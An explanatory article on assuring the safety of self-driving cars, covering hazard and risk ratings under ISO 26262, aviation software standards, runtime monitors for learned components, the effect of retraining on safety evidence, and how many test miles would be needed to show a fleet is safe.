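# Safety monitoring of self-driving vehicles, and how assurance moved from design and testing to systems that learn

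## What it means to assure a self-driving car

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving, using cameras, radar and other sensors. Since 2020, driverless taxis have carried passengers in a few cities, and many private cars can stay in their lane and keep their distance from the car ahead while a driver supervises. Safety assurance means showing that such a vehicle is safe enough for the use its makers intend. For most of the car's history, engineers did this by controlling the design, testing the product before sale and relying on the driver for the rest. That method is poorly suited to software that is trained on data, drives without a human and is replaced while the car is in service.

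### Hazard, risk and the safety case

Safety engineers start from hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm, such as a car failing to stop for a pedestrian in its path. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity, so the same failure is less risky at walking pace in a car park than at 60 km/h on an unlit road.

Engineers write requirements to reduce the risk. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), starts braking half a second after it detects a pedestrian, and then slows at 6 metres per second squared. It covers about 7 metres before braking and another 16 while braking (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). An engineer might therefore require the software to detect a pedestrian from at least 30 metres away, which leaves some margin over the 23 metres the car needs to stop.

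Verification means checking that the car meets this requirement as written. The team does this by measuring detection distances on a test track and in recorded scenes. Validation means checking that the requirement is right for the streets where the car will drive. A car that passed verification could still hit a child who steps out from behind a van ten metres ahead, because the child was hidden when the car was 30 metres away. With the same brakes and the same delay, the car can stop within ten metres only if it is travelling at about 30 km/h or less. After finding this problem during validation, the team would add a lower speed beside parked vehicles to the requirement.

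Assurance means having "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim is or will be true, a standard definition used in *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025). For safety, the claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, and what counts as reasonable depends on the moral and social standards of the day. A car may meet that standard before anyone can show that it does. Even a well-assured car may still hit someone. Nolte and colleagues argue that some risk always remains because developers cannot foresee every situation that a car will meet in its lifetime.

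How safe a self-driving car should be is disputed. The draft UN regulation on automated driving would require systems to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental think tank, warns in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) against relying on an overall comparison with human drivers. Total deaths could fall while most of the people still killed were children, which the public would probably not accept.

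Engineers write a safety case to justify their confidence that a system is safe. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes it as documented evidence joined to a structured chain of arguments, which someone must approve before deployment and maintain for as long as the system operates. For the pedestrian, the top claim might be that the risk of hitting one is acceptably low in a named district. Narrower claims about detection, planning and brakes support it, each with its test results and the assumptions those results depend on, such as clean camera lenses. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the first global rules for driverless systems, which the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted on 24 June 2026, are based on a safety case of this kind.

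### Who must notice that something is wrong

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. For safety, the most useful distinction between them is who must notice that something is wrong.

At levels 0 to 2, the driver is responsible for detecting and handling problems. The software may steer and brake, but if it misses a pedestrian, the driver has to see her and brake. At level 3, the software must detect that it is reaching its limits and alert the driver. The driver may look away until then but must respond to the alert. At levels 4 and 5, the software must detect the problem and bring the car to a safe state, and nobody on board has any duty to intervene. The only difference at level 5 is that the car has no limits on where and when it can drive.

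The important line is therefore between levels 2 and 3. Engineers call a system at level 3 or above an automated driving system, and it performs the whole driving task while engaged. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) explicitly includes avoiding crashes in that task. Under the UN rule on driver assistance (published on EUR-Lex), only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage from driving. An assistance system can control steering and speed just as continuously, but the driver remains responsible throughout.

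A level records the role that the design expects of the person and of the software, whatever either actually does, according to the joint ISO and SAE text at iTeh Standards, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. Levels don't measure quality, and they apply to individual features rather than whole cars. Tesla sells its "Full Self-Driving" as a level 2 feature, while Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis, operates at level 4. Mercedes-Benz offered level 3 in motorway traffic jams until January 2026, when it dropped the feature in favour of an upcoming level 2 feature.

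Every level below 5 has an operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the feature is meant to work. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* describes it as "when and where" a feature should function. The safety case applies only within that domain. If engineers measured the 30-metre detection distance on dry streets in daylight, they have no evidence about snow at night. An automated driving system also has to recognise when it has left its domain.

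### How the car drives, and how a monitor checks it

A Waymo engineer's talk, summarised by AI Engineer (2025), divides the driving task into perception, prediction and planning. Perception identifies what is around the car now, such as a person standing at the kerb. Prediction estimates what will happen next, including the chance that the person steps into the road. Planning chooses the car's path and speed, which control software turns into steering and braking. Neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules, took over perception first. Waymo's co-chief executive, interviewed by a16z, credits transformers, a type of network good at sequences, with extending machine learning to prediction and planning. Waymo's software still divides a scene into separate objects, but training now determines how it represents each one, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo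 and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. This makes the software hard to inspect, because no line in a network corresponds to a rule an engineer could read, such as "detect a pedestrian from 30 metres", and Nolte and colleagues point out that a slight change in the input can greatly change the output.

One response is to add a runtime monitor, a separate check that watches the system in operation and can raise an alarm or trigger a safe response. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor that detects failures of the learned component and moves the vehicle to a safe state. A monitor might compare the planned path with radar echoes and brake if the two conflict. Or it might flag input images unlike anything in the training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. The review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026)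 cites SMIRK, a research system that brakes for pedestrians, as an example of connecting this second kind of monitor to a full safety case. The driving software's architecture affects how much a monitor can check. Waymo writes in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) that its model produces explicit objects and road layouts alongside its learned internal representations, partly so that the car can validate safety as it drives.

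### Three kinds of change

A safety case describes a system at one moment. Three kinds of change can make it outdated, and people often confuse them.

With online learning, the network's parameters change in the vehicle as it drives. Two cars that left the factory identical would differ a month later, and each would be using parameters that nobody had tested. With retraining and release, engineers at the developer's site collect driving logs, train a new version, test it and send it to the fleet. The network in the car stays fixed between releases. The world can also change while the software stays the same. For example, a city may allow electric scooters, or winter coats may change the outline of pedestrians. The old test results are then weaker evidence, because the car now meets situations that differ from the tested ones. Engineers call this difference distribution shift.

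The ITF warns that the code in an automated vehicle "may substantially re-write itself" after certification and so invalidate the certificate. That would be a fair description of online learning, but the ITF presents it as a property of AI in vehicles generally. Companies' language can mislead too. Waymo (2024) wrote, "With every mile our autonomous vehicles drive, our AI models can learn", which is just as true of a fleet that sends its logs back to a training centre.

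Developers today commonly retrain the software and then release the new version. In the benchmark *ContinualDrive* (November 2026), Li, Mao and colleagues start from the fact that learned planners keep receiving updates after deployment, and they define an update as offline training with no learning on the vehicle. Changes in the world affect every car on the road, whatever its software. Online learning appears to have remained rare. Nolte and colleagues set it aside as a further category of difficulty, and they note that ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI safety in road vehicles, allows for "other requirements" in such cases. Regulators' advisers were wary of it early. At a UN working party in 2022, an expert from the International Telecommunication Union insisted that developers freeze and test AI software before deploying it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence*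 (2022). GlobalAutoRegs also records that in 2023 the union's expert advised the working party to consider a general ban on online learning in vehicles.

The distinction matters because someone can test a retrained version before any car drives with it. That test is necessary because even fine-tuning, a short round of further training, changes a network's parameters and makes earlier validation obsolete, as Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*. Li and colleagues tested two planners before and after updates, in simulations built from real driving logs. The first planner initially passed 32 of 56 scenarios. After the team had retrained all its parameters on seven groups of scenarios in turn, it failed 19 of those 32 and passed only 4 that it had failed before. For the second planner, the team trained only small added layers and replayed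 older examples. It then failed 1 of the 48 scenarios it had passed before and passed 2 that it had failed. These results show that a newer version can be worse, but they don't measure how often that happens in cars on the road, since neither planner was driving a real fleet.

The distinction between retraining and online learning could also become less clear. *AdaptAV* (Zhu, Ungrupulithaya and colleagues, 2026) proposes that vehicles continuously upload their data to the cloud, where a large, accurate model guides the retraining of the small onboard model, which is then sent back to the car. A faster cycle leaves less time to test the retrained model before it is used on the road.

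### Four assumptions

The older method of assurance made four assumptions: engineers can specify the behaviour they want, they can test it before release, a person can step in when the system fails, and the system doesn't change after release. If any of these stops being true, the results are still an accurate record of the tests, but they no longer support the claim that the car on the road is safe.

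A brake is straightforward to specify, but a pedestrian detector is much harder. Nobody can write down every shape that a person with an umbrella, a pram or a wheelchair may take, so the training images stand in for a definition. The safety engineer Philip Koopman has argued that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the V-shaped development process in which each stage of design has a matching stage of testing. Nolte and colleagues reply that much of the difficulty comes from the open world and would defeat hand-written software as well. The example of the child behind the van supports their reply, since that failure involves no neural network. But Koopman's objection still holds in one respect, because only learned components have the problem of a definition that exists solely as a collection of images.

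Dangerous events are rare, which limits what testing before release can show. The ITF notes that even billions of kilometres of driving would not guarantee encountering nearly all the situations that matter. Developers add simulation to test rare situations, and then have to show that the simulator matches real driving closely enough.

The rules themselves rely on a person. The ITF points out that existing safety assessments assume an operator in the vehicle, and ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars first published in 2011, takes into account the driver's ability to avoid harm after a fault appears. But the driver of a level 2 car may not be watching, and a level 4 car may not have a driver.

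For a long time, engineers could safely assume that a system would stay the same, so they seldom needed to state the assumption. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls certification from a single snapshot before deployment "poorly matched" to systems whose models, surroundings and data all change. The Assured Autonomy programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, had earlier aimed for assurance that continues during operation. For cars, Nolte and colleagues want developers to keep checking their assumptions against evidence from the road, to reassess and update the system when an assumption fails, and in severe cases to ground the fleet until they have dealt with the problem.

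## Up to 2011: controlled design and a driver who can take over

The older method of assurance was developed for mechanical parts, which wear out. Some brake hoses fail early and others late, and engineers can measure the failure rate on a test bench. Software doesn't wear out, but a wrong line of code is wrong from the day it's written, and every copy of the program contains it. The program fails whenever a particular combination of inputs triggers the error, and a year of running without that combination won't reveal it. Engineers call an error like this a systematic fault.

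Testing finds many systematic faults, but it can't show that the remaining ones will cause failures rarely enough. In aviation, the usual target for a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing is about one in a billion per flight hour. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains how such a figure could be derived. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10 million hours. If each has ten systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, each of those hundred failures must be rarer than about once in a billion hours for the type to finish its life without a crash. One computer would have to run for 114,000 years to reach a billion hours, so engineers judged software largely by how its developers had made it.

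### From IEC 61508 to ISO 26262

Britain's Health and Safety Executive was early to turn this idea into a grade. According to *SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005), the agency's guidelines for programmable equipment introduced a "level of safety integrity" to indicate how careful the development had to be, because specialists thought they could not treat software failures as probabilities.

IEC 61508, an international standard dating from the late 1990s, extended the idea to most industries. It covers functional safety, which IEC (2022) defines as the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, describes the standard as new for its time in requiring developers to reduce risk until it was acceptable, whereas earlier practice had been to look for everything that could go dangerously wrong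 and fix it. Each of the standard's four main integrity levels has a list of recommended development techniques and a maximum rate of dangerous failures, which reintroduced the probabilities that the British guidelines had avoided. For equipment in continuous use, the limit runs from one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours at level 1 to one in 100 million hours at level 4.

Aviation had its own software guidance, DO-178, from 1982. The 1992 revision, DO-178B, sorts software into levels A to E by the worst consequence of its failure. Developers must meet 66 objectives for level A, 65 for level B, 57 for level C and 28 for level D. The objectives cover plans, reviews, tests and records, and an independent team must carry out some of this work. Regulators then approve the complete aircraft or engine, never the software alone, because many hazards come from unexpected interactions between systems.

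Carmakers received an equivalent in November 2011, when the first edition of ISO 26262 adapted IEC 61508 to passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. In *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, written for the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Van Eikema Hommes (2016) compared it with other standards, including DO-178C, the next revision of the aircraft standard. ISO 26262 grades hazards by automotive safety integrity level, from A (lowest) to D (highest). *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that the standard merges two decisions that IEC 61508 keeps separate: how much to reduce a risk and how dependable the risk reduction must be.

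The car standard, ISO 26262, also treats the driver's ability to cope as a separate factor in grading a hazard, so a hazard that would otherwise be fatal can receive a lower grade. In DO-178, the software level depends on severity alone, although the definitions of severity consider whether the crew could still cope.

The first edition covers only hazards caused by malfunctions, meaning departures from the maker's design intent. Van Eikema Hommes warns that this can miss dangers that arise while every part works as designed. The child who steps out from behind a parked van is an example, since the car's sensors, software and brakes may all be free of faults.

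### One function down and up the V

Engineers break the vehicle's functions down into smaller and smaller requirements on the left side of the V, write the code at the bottom, and test larger and larger assemblies on the right. One example is electric power steering, in which a motor adds to the driver's effort at the wheel. Rau, at NHTSA, applied the early stages of ISO 26262 to generic systems of this kind. The figures below are invented for illustration.

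The team begins with a hazard analysis, in which it identifies what the car might do if the steering system malfunctioned. For example, the motor might turn the wheels while the car is travelling at speed and the driver has not moved the steering wheel, sending the car into oncoming traffic. From this hazard the team derives the safety goal that the motor must never steer the car in a way the driver cannot correct. The team assigns the goal an integrity level, which the requirements beneath it normally inherit.

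Next, engineers turn the goal into a requirement that a programmer can implement. They might require the software to switch off the motor if its torque differs from what the driver's input calls for by more than 3 newton metres for 20 milliseconds. The programmer then writes a few lines of code that compare the two values, measure how long the difference lasts and open a switch.

Testing then works back up from the code to the whole car, starting with unit tests that run those few lines alone. With a difference of 2.9 newton metres, the motor must stay on however long the difference lasts. With 3.1, it must still be on after 19 milliseconds and off after 21. For the integration tests, engineers load the code onto the real control unit, corrupt the sensor signal and check that the motor stops in time. For validation, they trigger the fault without warning while people drive on a closed track,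 and measure whether the cars stay in lane. If the cars drift out, the programmer may have implemented the limit of 3 newton metres correctly, but the limit was too high.

Throughout, the team keeps a record that links each safety goal to its requirements, each requirement to its code, and the code to its tests. This traceability shows that every requirement has code and a test, and that all the code serves a requirement. It cannot reveal a hazard that nobody listed, because the links can all be complete without it.

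Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. The simplest version counts lines. For level A aircraft software, DO-178B requires a stricter version called modified condition/decision coverage, in which tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the steering software must switch off the motor if the torque error lasts too long or if the sensor reports a fault. Two tests, one with no problem and one with a torque error, would exercise both outcomes but could miss a mistake in the sensor check. The stricter measure therefore requires a third test, with a sensor fault alone.

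Rushby explains that developers must derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so a gap may expose code that no requirement explains or a requirement too vague to test, as well as a missing test. Full coverage doesn't show that 3 newton metres is the right limit. The measure also depends on the program's decisions being visible in its code, so it works poorly for neural networks.

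### How the driver lowers the rating

Engineers set the integrity level by rating each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs up to E4 and describes how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, regardless of how often the malfunction occurs. Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). The first edition defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved", who may include passengers and people near the car as well as the driver.

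*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a simple way to combine the ratings. Adding the three numbers gives level D for a total of 10, C for 9, B for 8 and A for 7. A lower total, or a zero on any scale, gives no integrity level. Engineers label such a hazard QM, for quality management, because ordinary quality procedures are enough for it. For hazards with severity S3, the results are:

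| Exposure | C1: simply controllable | C2: normally controllable | C3: difficult or impossible to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4: high | B | C | D |
| E3: medium | A | B | C |
| E2: low | QM | A | B |
| E1: very low | QM | QM | A |

If the motor steers the car into oncoming traffic, the crash could kill however strong the motor is, so severity is S3. Cars meet oncoming traffic on most journeys, so exposure is E4. If the motor is too strong for drivers to resist, controllability is C3 and the hazard is level D. If the engineers fit a weaker motor and most drivers can hold the car in its lane, controllability becomes C2 and the level drops to C. If holding the car in its lane is simple, controllability is C1 and the level is B.

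The discount can remove a hazard from the safety process. Van Eikema Hommes considers a car leaving a motorway on a tightly curved ramp with adaptive cruise control engaged. The forward radar may lose the car ahead, and the system may fail to slow down. She rates severity at S3, exposure at E2 and, following the standard's examples, controllability at C0 or C1, which gives a rating of QM. A hazard takes the worst rating found in any driving situation, so this one might end up higher once the team has examined the others. But she finds it unclear what evidence supports such confidence in the driver, given the trouble airline pilots have had sharing control with automation.

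Good evidence would be hard to get in any case, because drivers' reactions depend on the person, the warning and the design of the controls, and engineers assign the rating before most of those details exist. Testing a representative group of drivers for every new design takes time and money, so experts often estimate instead. Without valid data, Van Eikema Hommes regards severity alone as the most conservative measure, as in the aircraft guidance. Some in the industry objected to the cost, and others replied that mass production would absorb it.

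### Taking the driver away

Now suppose the steering motor stops working on a bend. In an ordinary car the wheel becomes heavy, but the driver can still turn it. Engineers might rate this S3, E4 and C1, which gives level B. In a driverless car nobody is holding the wheel, so controllability becomes C3 and the same failure is level D. The cruise-control hazard on the ramp also rises, from QM to level B.

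The design has to change as well as the rating. Switching off a faulty motor was the safe response when a driver could take over the steering, but without a driver it leaves the car with no steering. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*, a 2020 analysis of building automated vehicles from existing ones, concludes that driverless systems will unavoidably have requirements at high integrity levels. It also concludes that engineers must re-analyse the parts they carry over from conventional vehicles, because those parts inherit stricter requirements than their designers had in mind. It calls for redundancy across most of the system, so that no single fault can prevent the vehicle from reaching a safe stop.

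*On the Application of ISO 26262* predicts that the controllability rating will generally rise to C3 from automation level 3 upwards, because the person on board may be blind or may never have learned to drive. That reason fits levels 4 and 5 better, since a level 3 driver must be able to respond to an alert. C3 can still apply at level 3, however, because a driver who is reading cannot correct a steering fault that puts the car in the wrong lane within a second.

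The rest of the method still works without a driver. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) presents a detailed ISO 26262 analysis of a level 4 vehicle that guards roadworks on motorway hard shoulders with no human supervision. The definition of controllability also includes people outside the vehicle, so a pedestrian's chance of stepping out of the way could still count.

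Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose that the vehicle's own backup system take over the driver's role. They define "transferability" as the vehicle's ability to hand control from its main driving software to a fallback that reaches a safe state in time. It has four classes, from T0, a seamless transfer, to T3, no achievable fallback. To claim a class, developers would have to report a measured success rate, with its statistical uncertainty, for stated faults and driving conditions.

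Shinde and colleagues would also compare the class claimed in the design with the class achieved on the road. A truck's design might claim T1 because the truck can pull onto the hard shoulder, but the truck might achieve only T3 where roadworks block the shoulder. They would treat the claim as invalid in those conditions unless the developer changed the design or kept the truck off such roads. They leave the pass marks to be set for each type of vehicle and operating domain. A companion measure, "predictability", covers how well people outside the vehicle can anticipate what it will do.

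### Changing as little as possible

Evidence from the V applies only to the version that went through it. ISO 26262 therefore requires developers to control changes formally and assess how each one affects the safety requirements. Suppose the carmaker fits a stronger motor to make the steering lighter. In the impact analysis, engineers follow the trace links from the motor to everything that depends on it. The team based the limit of 3 newton metres on how well drivers coped with the old motor, so it must repeat the track tests and perhaps choose a new limit. It must then change the code and rerun the unit and integration tests. It also reruns tests on functions that should not have changed, in case they have.

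This work gives engineers one reason to change little. They have another because both IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 let developers cite years of trouble-free service as evidence for an existing component, and a modified component has no such history of its own. Rushby suggests that aviation's standards work partly because the industry changes slowly, with 10 to 20 years between generations of aircraft.

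The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, analysed 3,140 recalls between 1992 and 1998 and attributed 242 to software. In 192 of those (79%), developers had introduced the defect while changing the software after its release. The FDA reports these figures in *General Principles of Software Validation*, which has a separate section on validation after a change. The figures don't show that a typical change is dangerous, because they leave out changes that caused no recall.

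Leaving software alone has risks too. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes how controllers at a Californian air traffic centre lost radio contact with aircraft in September 2004. A timer in the software had reached zero and shut the system down. The aviation regulator knew of the fault and was distributing a correction. It had ordered staff to restart the system every 30 days in the meantime, but they failed to do so. On at least five occasions, aircraft came closer together than the rules allow.

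### Certify first, recall later

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set the performance required in specified tests. They do not need official approval of a design before sale, whereas in Europe an authority must first approve each type of vehicle. If a safety defect appears later, the manufacturer must notify NHTSA and the owners and repair the vehicles free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate defects and order a recall.

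Federal officials consider hazards when they write a standard, and a vehicle complies if it passes the tests, without a hazard analysis of the individual product. ISO 26262 requires this analysis but is voluntary. An American carmaker in 2011 could therefore sell a car with new steering software without first showing a regulator how that software might fail.

The arrangement relies on someone noticing defects on the road. The National Research Council records that in 2005 Toyota identified a software flaw in 23,900 Prius cars that could make them stall or shut down at high speed. But electronic failures may leave no physical evidence for investigators, according to a National Academy of Sciences study cited by Van Eikema Hommes. The study recommended that NHTSA engage more closely with the industry's standards. NHTSA's *Request for Comment on Automotive Electronic Control Systems Safety and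 Security* (2014) shows that the agency was still examining whether vehicle electronics needed their own safety standards.

### The evidence behind the process

Aviation is the strongest evidence for controlled design. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Software had also prevented crashes by improving ground-proximity warnings, which largely eliminated accidents in which disoriented pilots flew sound aircraft into the ground. Such accidents had previously caused half of all aviation deaths. The record has looked weaker since the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software, working as its designers had specified, repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

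Rushby found that essentially all the in-flight software failures he knew of came from wrong requirements, and none came from programming errors. Van Eikema Hommes reports that flawed requirements cause most software-related accidents in general. The V model works well for checking code against requirements, but getting the requirements right depends on people's foresight.

Even for aircraft certification, Rushby concluded that "it is not known exactly how well it works, nor why". He saw a gap between the safety targets, which are failure rates, and the certification objectives, which are about correctness. To connect them, he multiplied the chance that a program contains any dangerous fault by the chance that a program with such a fault fails. Certification gives developers no credit for the second factor, so the development process alone would have to reduce the chance of a dangerous fault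 to about one in a billion.

Rushby doubts that it does. Based on several incidents involving software, he thinks the actual failure rate may be one in 10 million hours or worse. If extensive testing of whole aircraft keeps the second factor below one in a thousand, the process may deliver only about one in 10,000 for the first. Much of the safety would then come from testing that the standard doesn't count.

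Direct comparisons are rare. The National Research Council cites a study of aircraft software certified to levels A and B, which found no discernible difference in the number of anomalies left in the code, many of them serious. Level A differed mainly in requiring stricter code coverage. In a survey the council also cites, 59% of respondents said this kind of testing rarely revealed errors, and 12% said it never did. These results are evidence against coverage testing as a way to find bugs, but weaker evidence against its other purpose, which is to force developers to write detailed requirements before the tests begin.

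Ladkin's general objection to IEC 61508 is that most of its software requirements concern the development process, and nobody has reliably demonstrated that process affects the quality of the product. Suppose a summer intern uses a theorem prover to show that a design meets its requirements. The developer can then say that it used "formal methods", as the standard recommends for the most critical software, even if the intern misunderstood the requirements or checked a different design from the one in the product.

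Bishop sees "no technical basis" for connecting the recommended techniques with the failure rates. He instead uses an upper bound on the failure rate after testing. If developers fix every fault the first time it causes a failure, the rate is at most *N* / (*e* × *T*), where *N* is the number of faults at the start, *T* is the hours of testing and *e* is about 2.718. The bound assumes that conditions in service match those in the tests. To reach the level 1 limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours after 10,000 hours of testing, *N* can be no more than 0.27, so there must be about a 73% chance that the program contains no dangerous fault.

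He then applied the formula to a real program of 200,000 lines, whose developers had followed a level 1 process. They had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained. After 1,060 hours of final testing, the bound guaranteed only 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures. The equipment later ran for 3,000 hours without one, so the estimate was probably pessimistic, but that was far too little running time to show that the program met the level 1 target of 100,000 hours. The system was acceptable because other safeguards limited the harm. Bishop calculated that the same process could meet the target for a program of 10,000 lines, because smaller programs tend to have fewer faults.

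## From 1993: how much testing would show that a car is safe

If a careful process can't guarantee a failure rate, the obvious alternative is to measure one by running the system and counting failures. Two papers published in 1993 calculated how long this would take for the most critical software, and both concluded that it would take too long to be practical. People later applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars, first to argue that road testing could not prove them safe, and then to interpret the records of fleets that had driven hundreds of millions of miles.

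### Ten billion hours

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight computer that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure must then be about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Engineers need to see at least one failure to estimate the rate, so they would wait that long on average if they tested one computer. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but a single failure is still too few for a trustworthy estimate.

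The two NASA researchers then consider whether a reliability growth model could shorten the testing. Developers usually fix bugs as they appear, so the failure rate falls, and the model extrapolates that trend. In an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six successive versions. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight target. At ten inputs per second, the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

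Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows down because bugs that often cause failures appear early, leaving the ones that rarely do. In the test data they give from a command-and-control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times.

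A bad fix can make a program less reliable by any amount, yet most reliability growth models assume that every fix works or that the occasional bad one averages out. To be confident that a repaired program is even as reliable as before, engineers would have to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. This is a bigger problem for self-driving cars than it was for aircraft, because retraining can change every parameter in a network.

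### From hours to miles

The calculation for cars starts with a simplification. Suppose every mile carries the same small probability *p* of a death, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − *p*, and the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the car's true death rate were *p* or higher, a clean record over *n* miles would be at most this likely. An assessor who wants confidence *C* that the rate is lower than *p* therefore keeps driving until this chance has fallen to 1 − *C*:

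(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is about −3, and for a very small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the test length is about 3/*p*. To show that something happens less than once in a million miles, a car must drive about three million miles without it happening.

Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to American roads in *Driving to Safety*, their 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so the test would take about 12.5 years.

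Here, 95% confidence means that a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have only a 5% chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean there would be a 95% chance that the cars were as safe as people. A fleet with one-fifth of the human death rate would still have about a 45% chance of failing by having at least one death in 275 million miles.

A clean record is the easiest case. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its own rate to within 20%, or to show that it was 20% better than human drivers:

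| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

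The last row is based on an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With a 50% chance, the figure for deaths falls to 5 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% better than people, it would rise to 215 billion, which would take the hundred cars nearly 10,000 years. These figures are optimistic because they treat the human rate as fixed and exactly known, although it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

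Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that a much larger fleet would shorten the testing. Ten thousand cars would cover the 275 million miles in about six weeks. But a fleet that size would already be a widespread deployment, which would expose the public to the risk while the developer gathered the evidence.

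Bishop (2016), who also calculated the upper bound on failure rates after testing, suggested counting crashes instead in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*. He argued that seat belts and airbags still protect people in a driverless car, so the crash rate may be the more important measure, and that about a million miles would be enough to test it. This is practical, but it assumes that a driverless car's crashes are no deadlier than those of human drivers. Software that avoided almost every minor collision but occasionally failed to see a pedestrian at full speed could pass a test based on crashes and still kill more people than human drivers do.

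### What an update does to the count

The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same. New software may change *p*, so the count of miles goes back to zero unless there is a reason to carry the old miles over. MITRE's *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) warns that after an update to the software or decision model, earlier miles driven on the road or in simulation may no longer indicate how safe the vehicle is.

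Waymo's fleet had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, an average of about 3.9 million miles a week between those dates. At that pace, one version would have to stay in service for 71 weeks to drive 275 million miles without a death. The table covers shorter, illustrative intervals, and its last column gives the lowest death rate that a record with no deaths could support with 95% confidence.

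| Time between releases | Miles on one version | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3.9 million | 77 |
| 4 weeks | 15.6 million | 19 |
| 13 weeks | 51 million | 5.9 |
| 52 weeks | 203 million | 1.5 |

With a release every four weeks, a record with no deaths could rule out only death rates above about 18 times the national average. A fleet ten times as large would need seven weeks to reach 275 million miles, which is still longer than the time between releases.

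Companies that test cars with a safety driver must publish their disengagements, the occasions when the human takes over. These have become less frequent, but Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this trend is poor evidence of safety. One of their two reasons is that the figures also depend on the driver, who may intervene unnecessarily or miss a danger. Better software may make this worse, because a driver who trusts the car pays less attention.

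Their second reason applies to any trend, even one based on perfect data. A system can improve overall even if some updates make it worse. The latest version is the one that matters, and a model based on earlier versions can't show that this version is worse until it starts failing. A trend would miss a change like the one in Li and colleagues' simulations, where a planner got worse after retraining.

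### Giving credit for what engineers already know

The calculations so far leave out what engineers know about a car before it drives on the road. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as the car drives. The usual method requires a probability for every possible rate, which is far more detail than anyone can justify. When deaths are very rare, this invented detail can largely determine the result.

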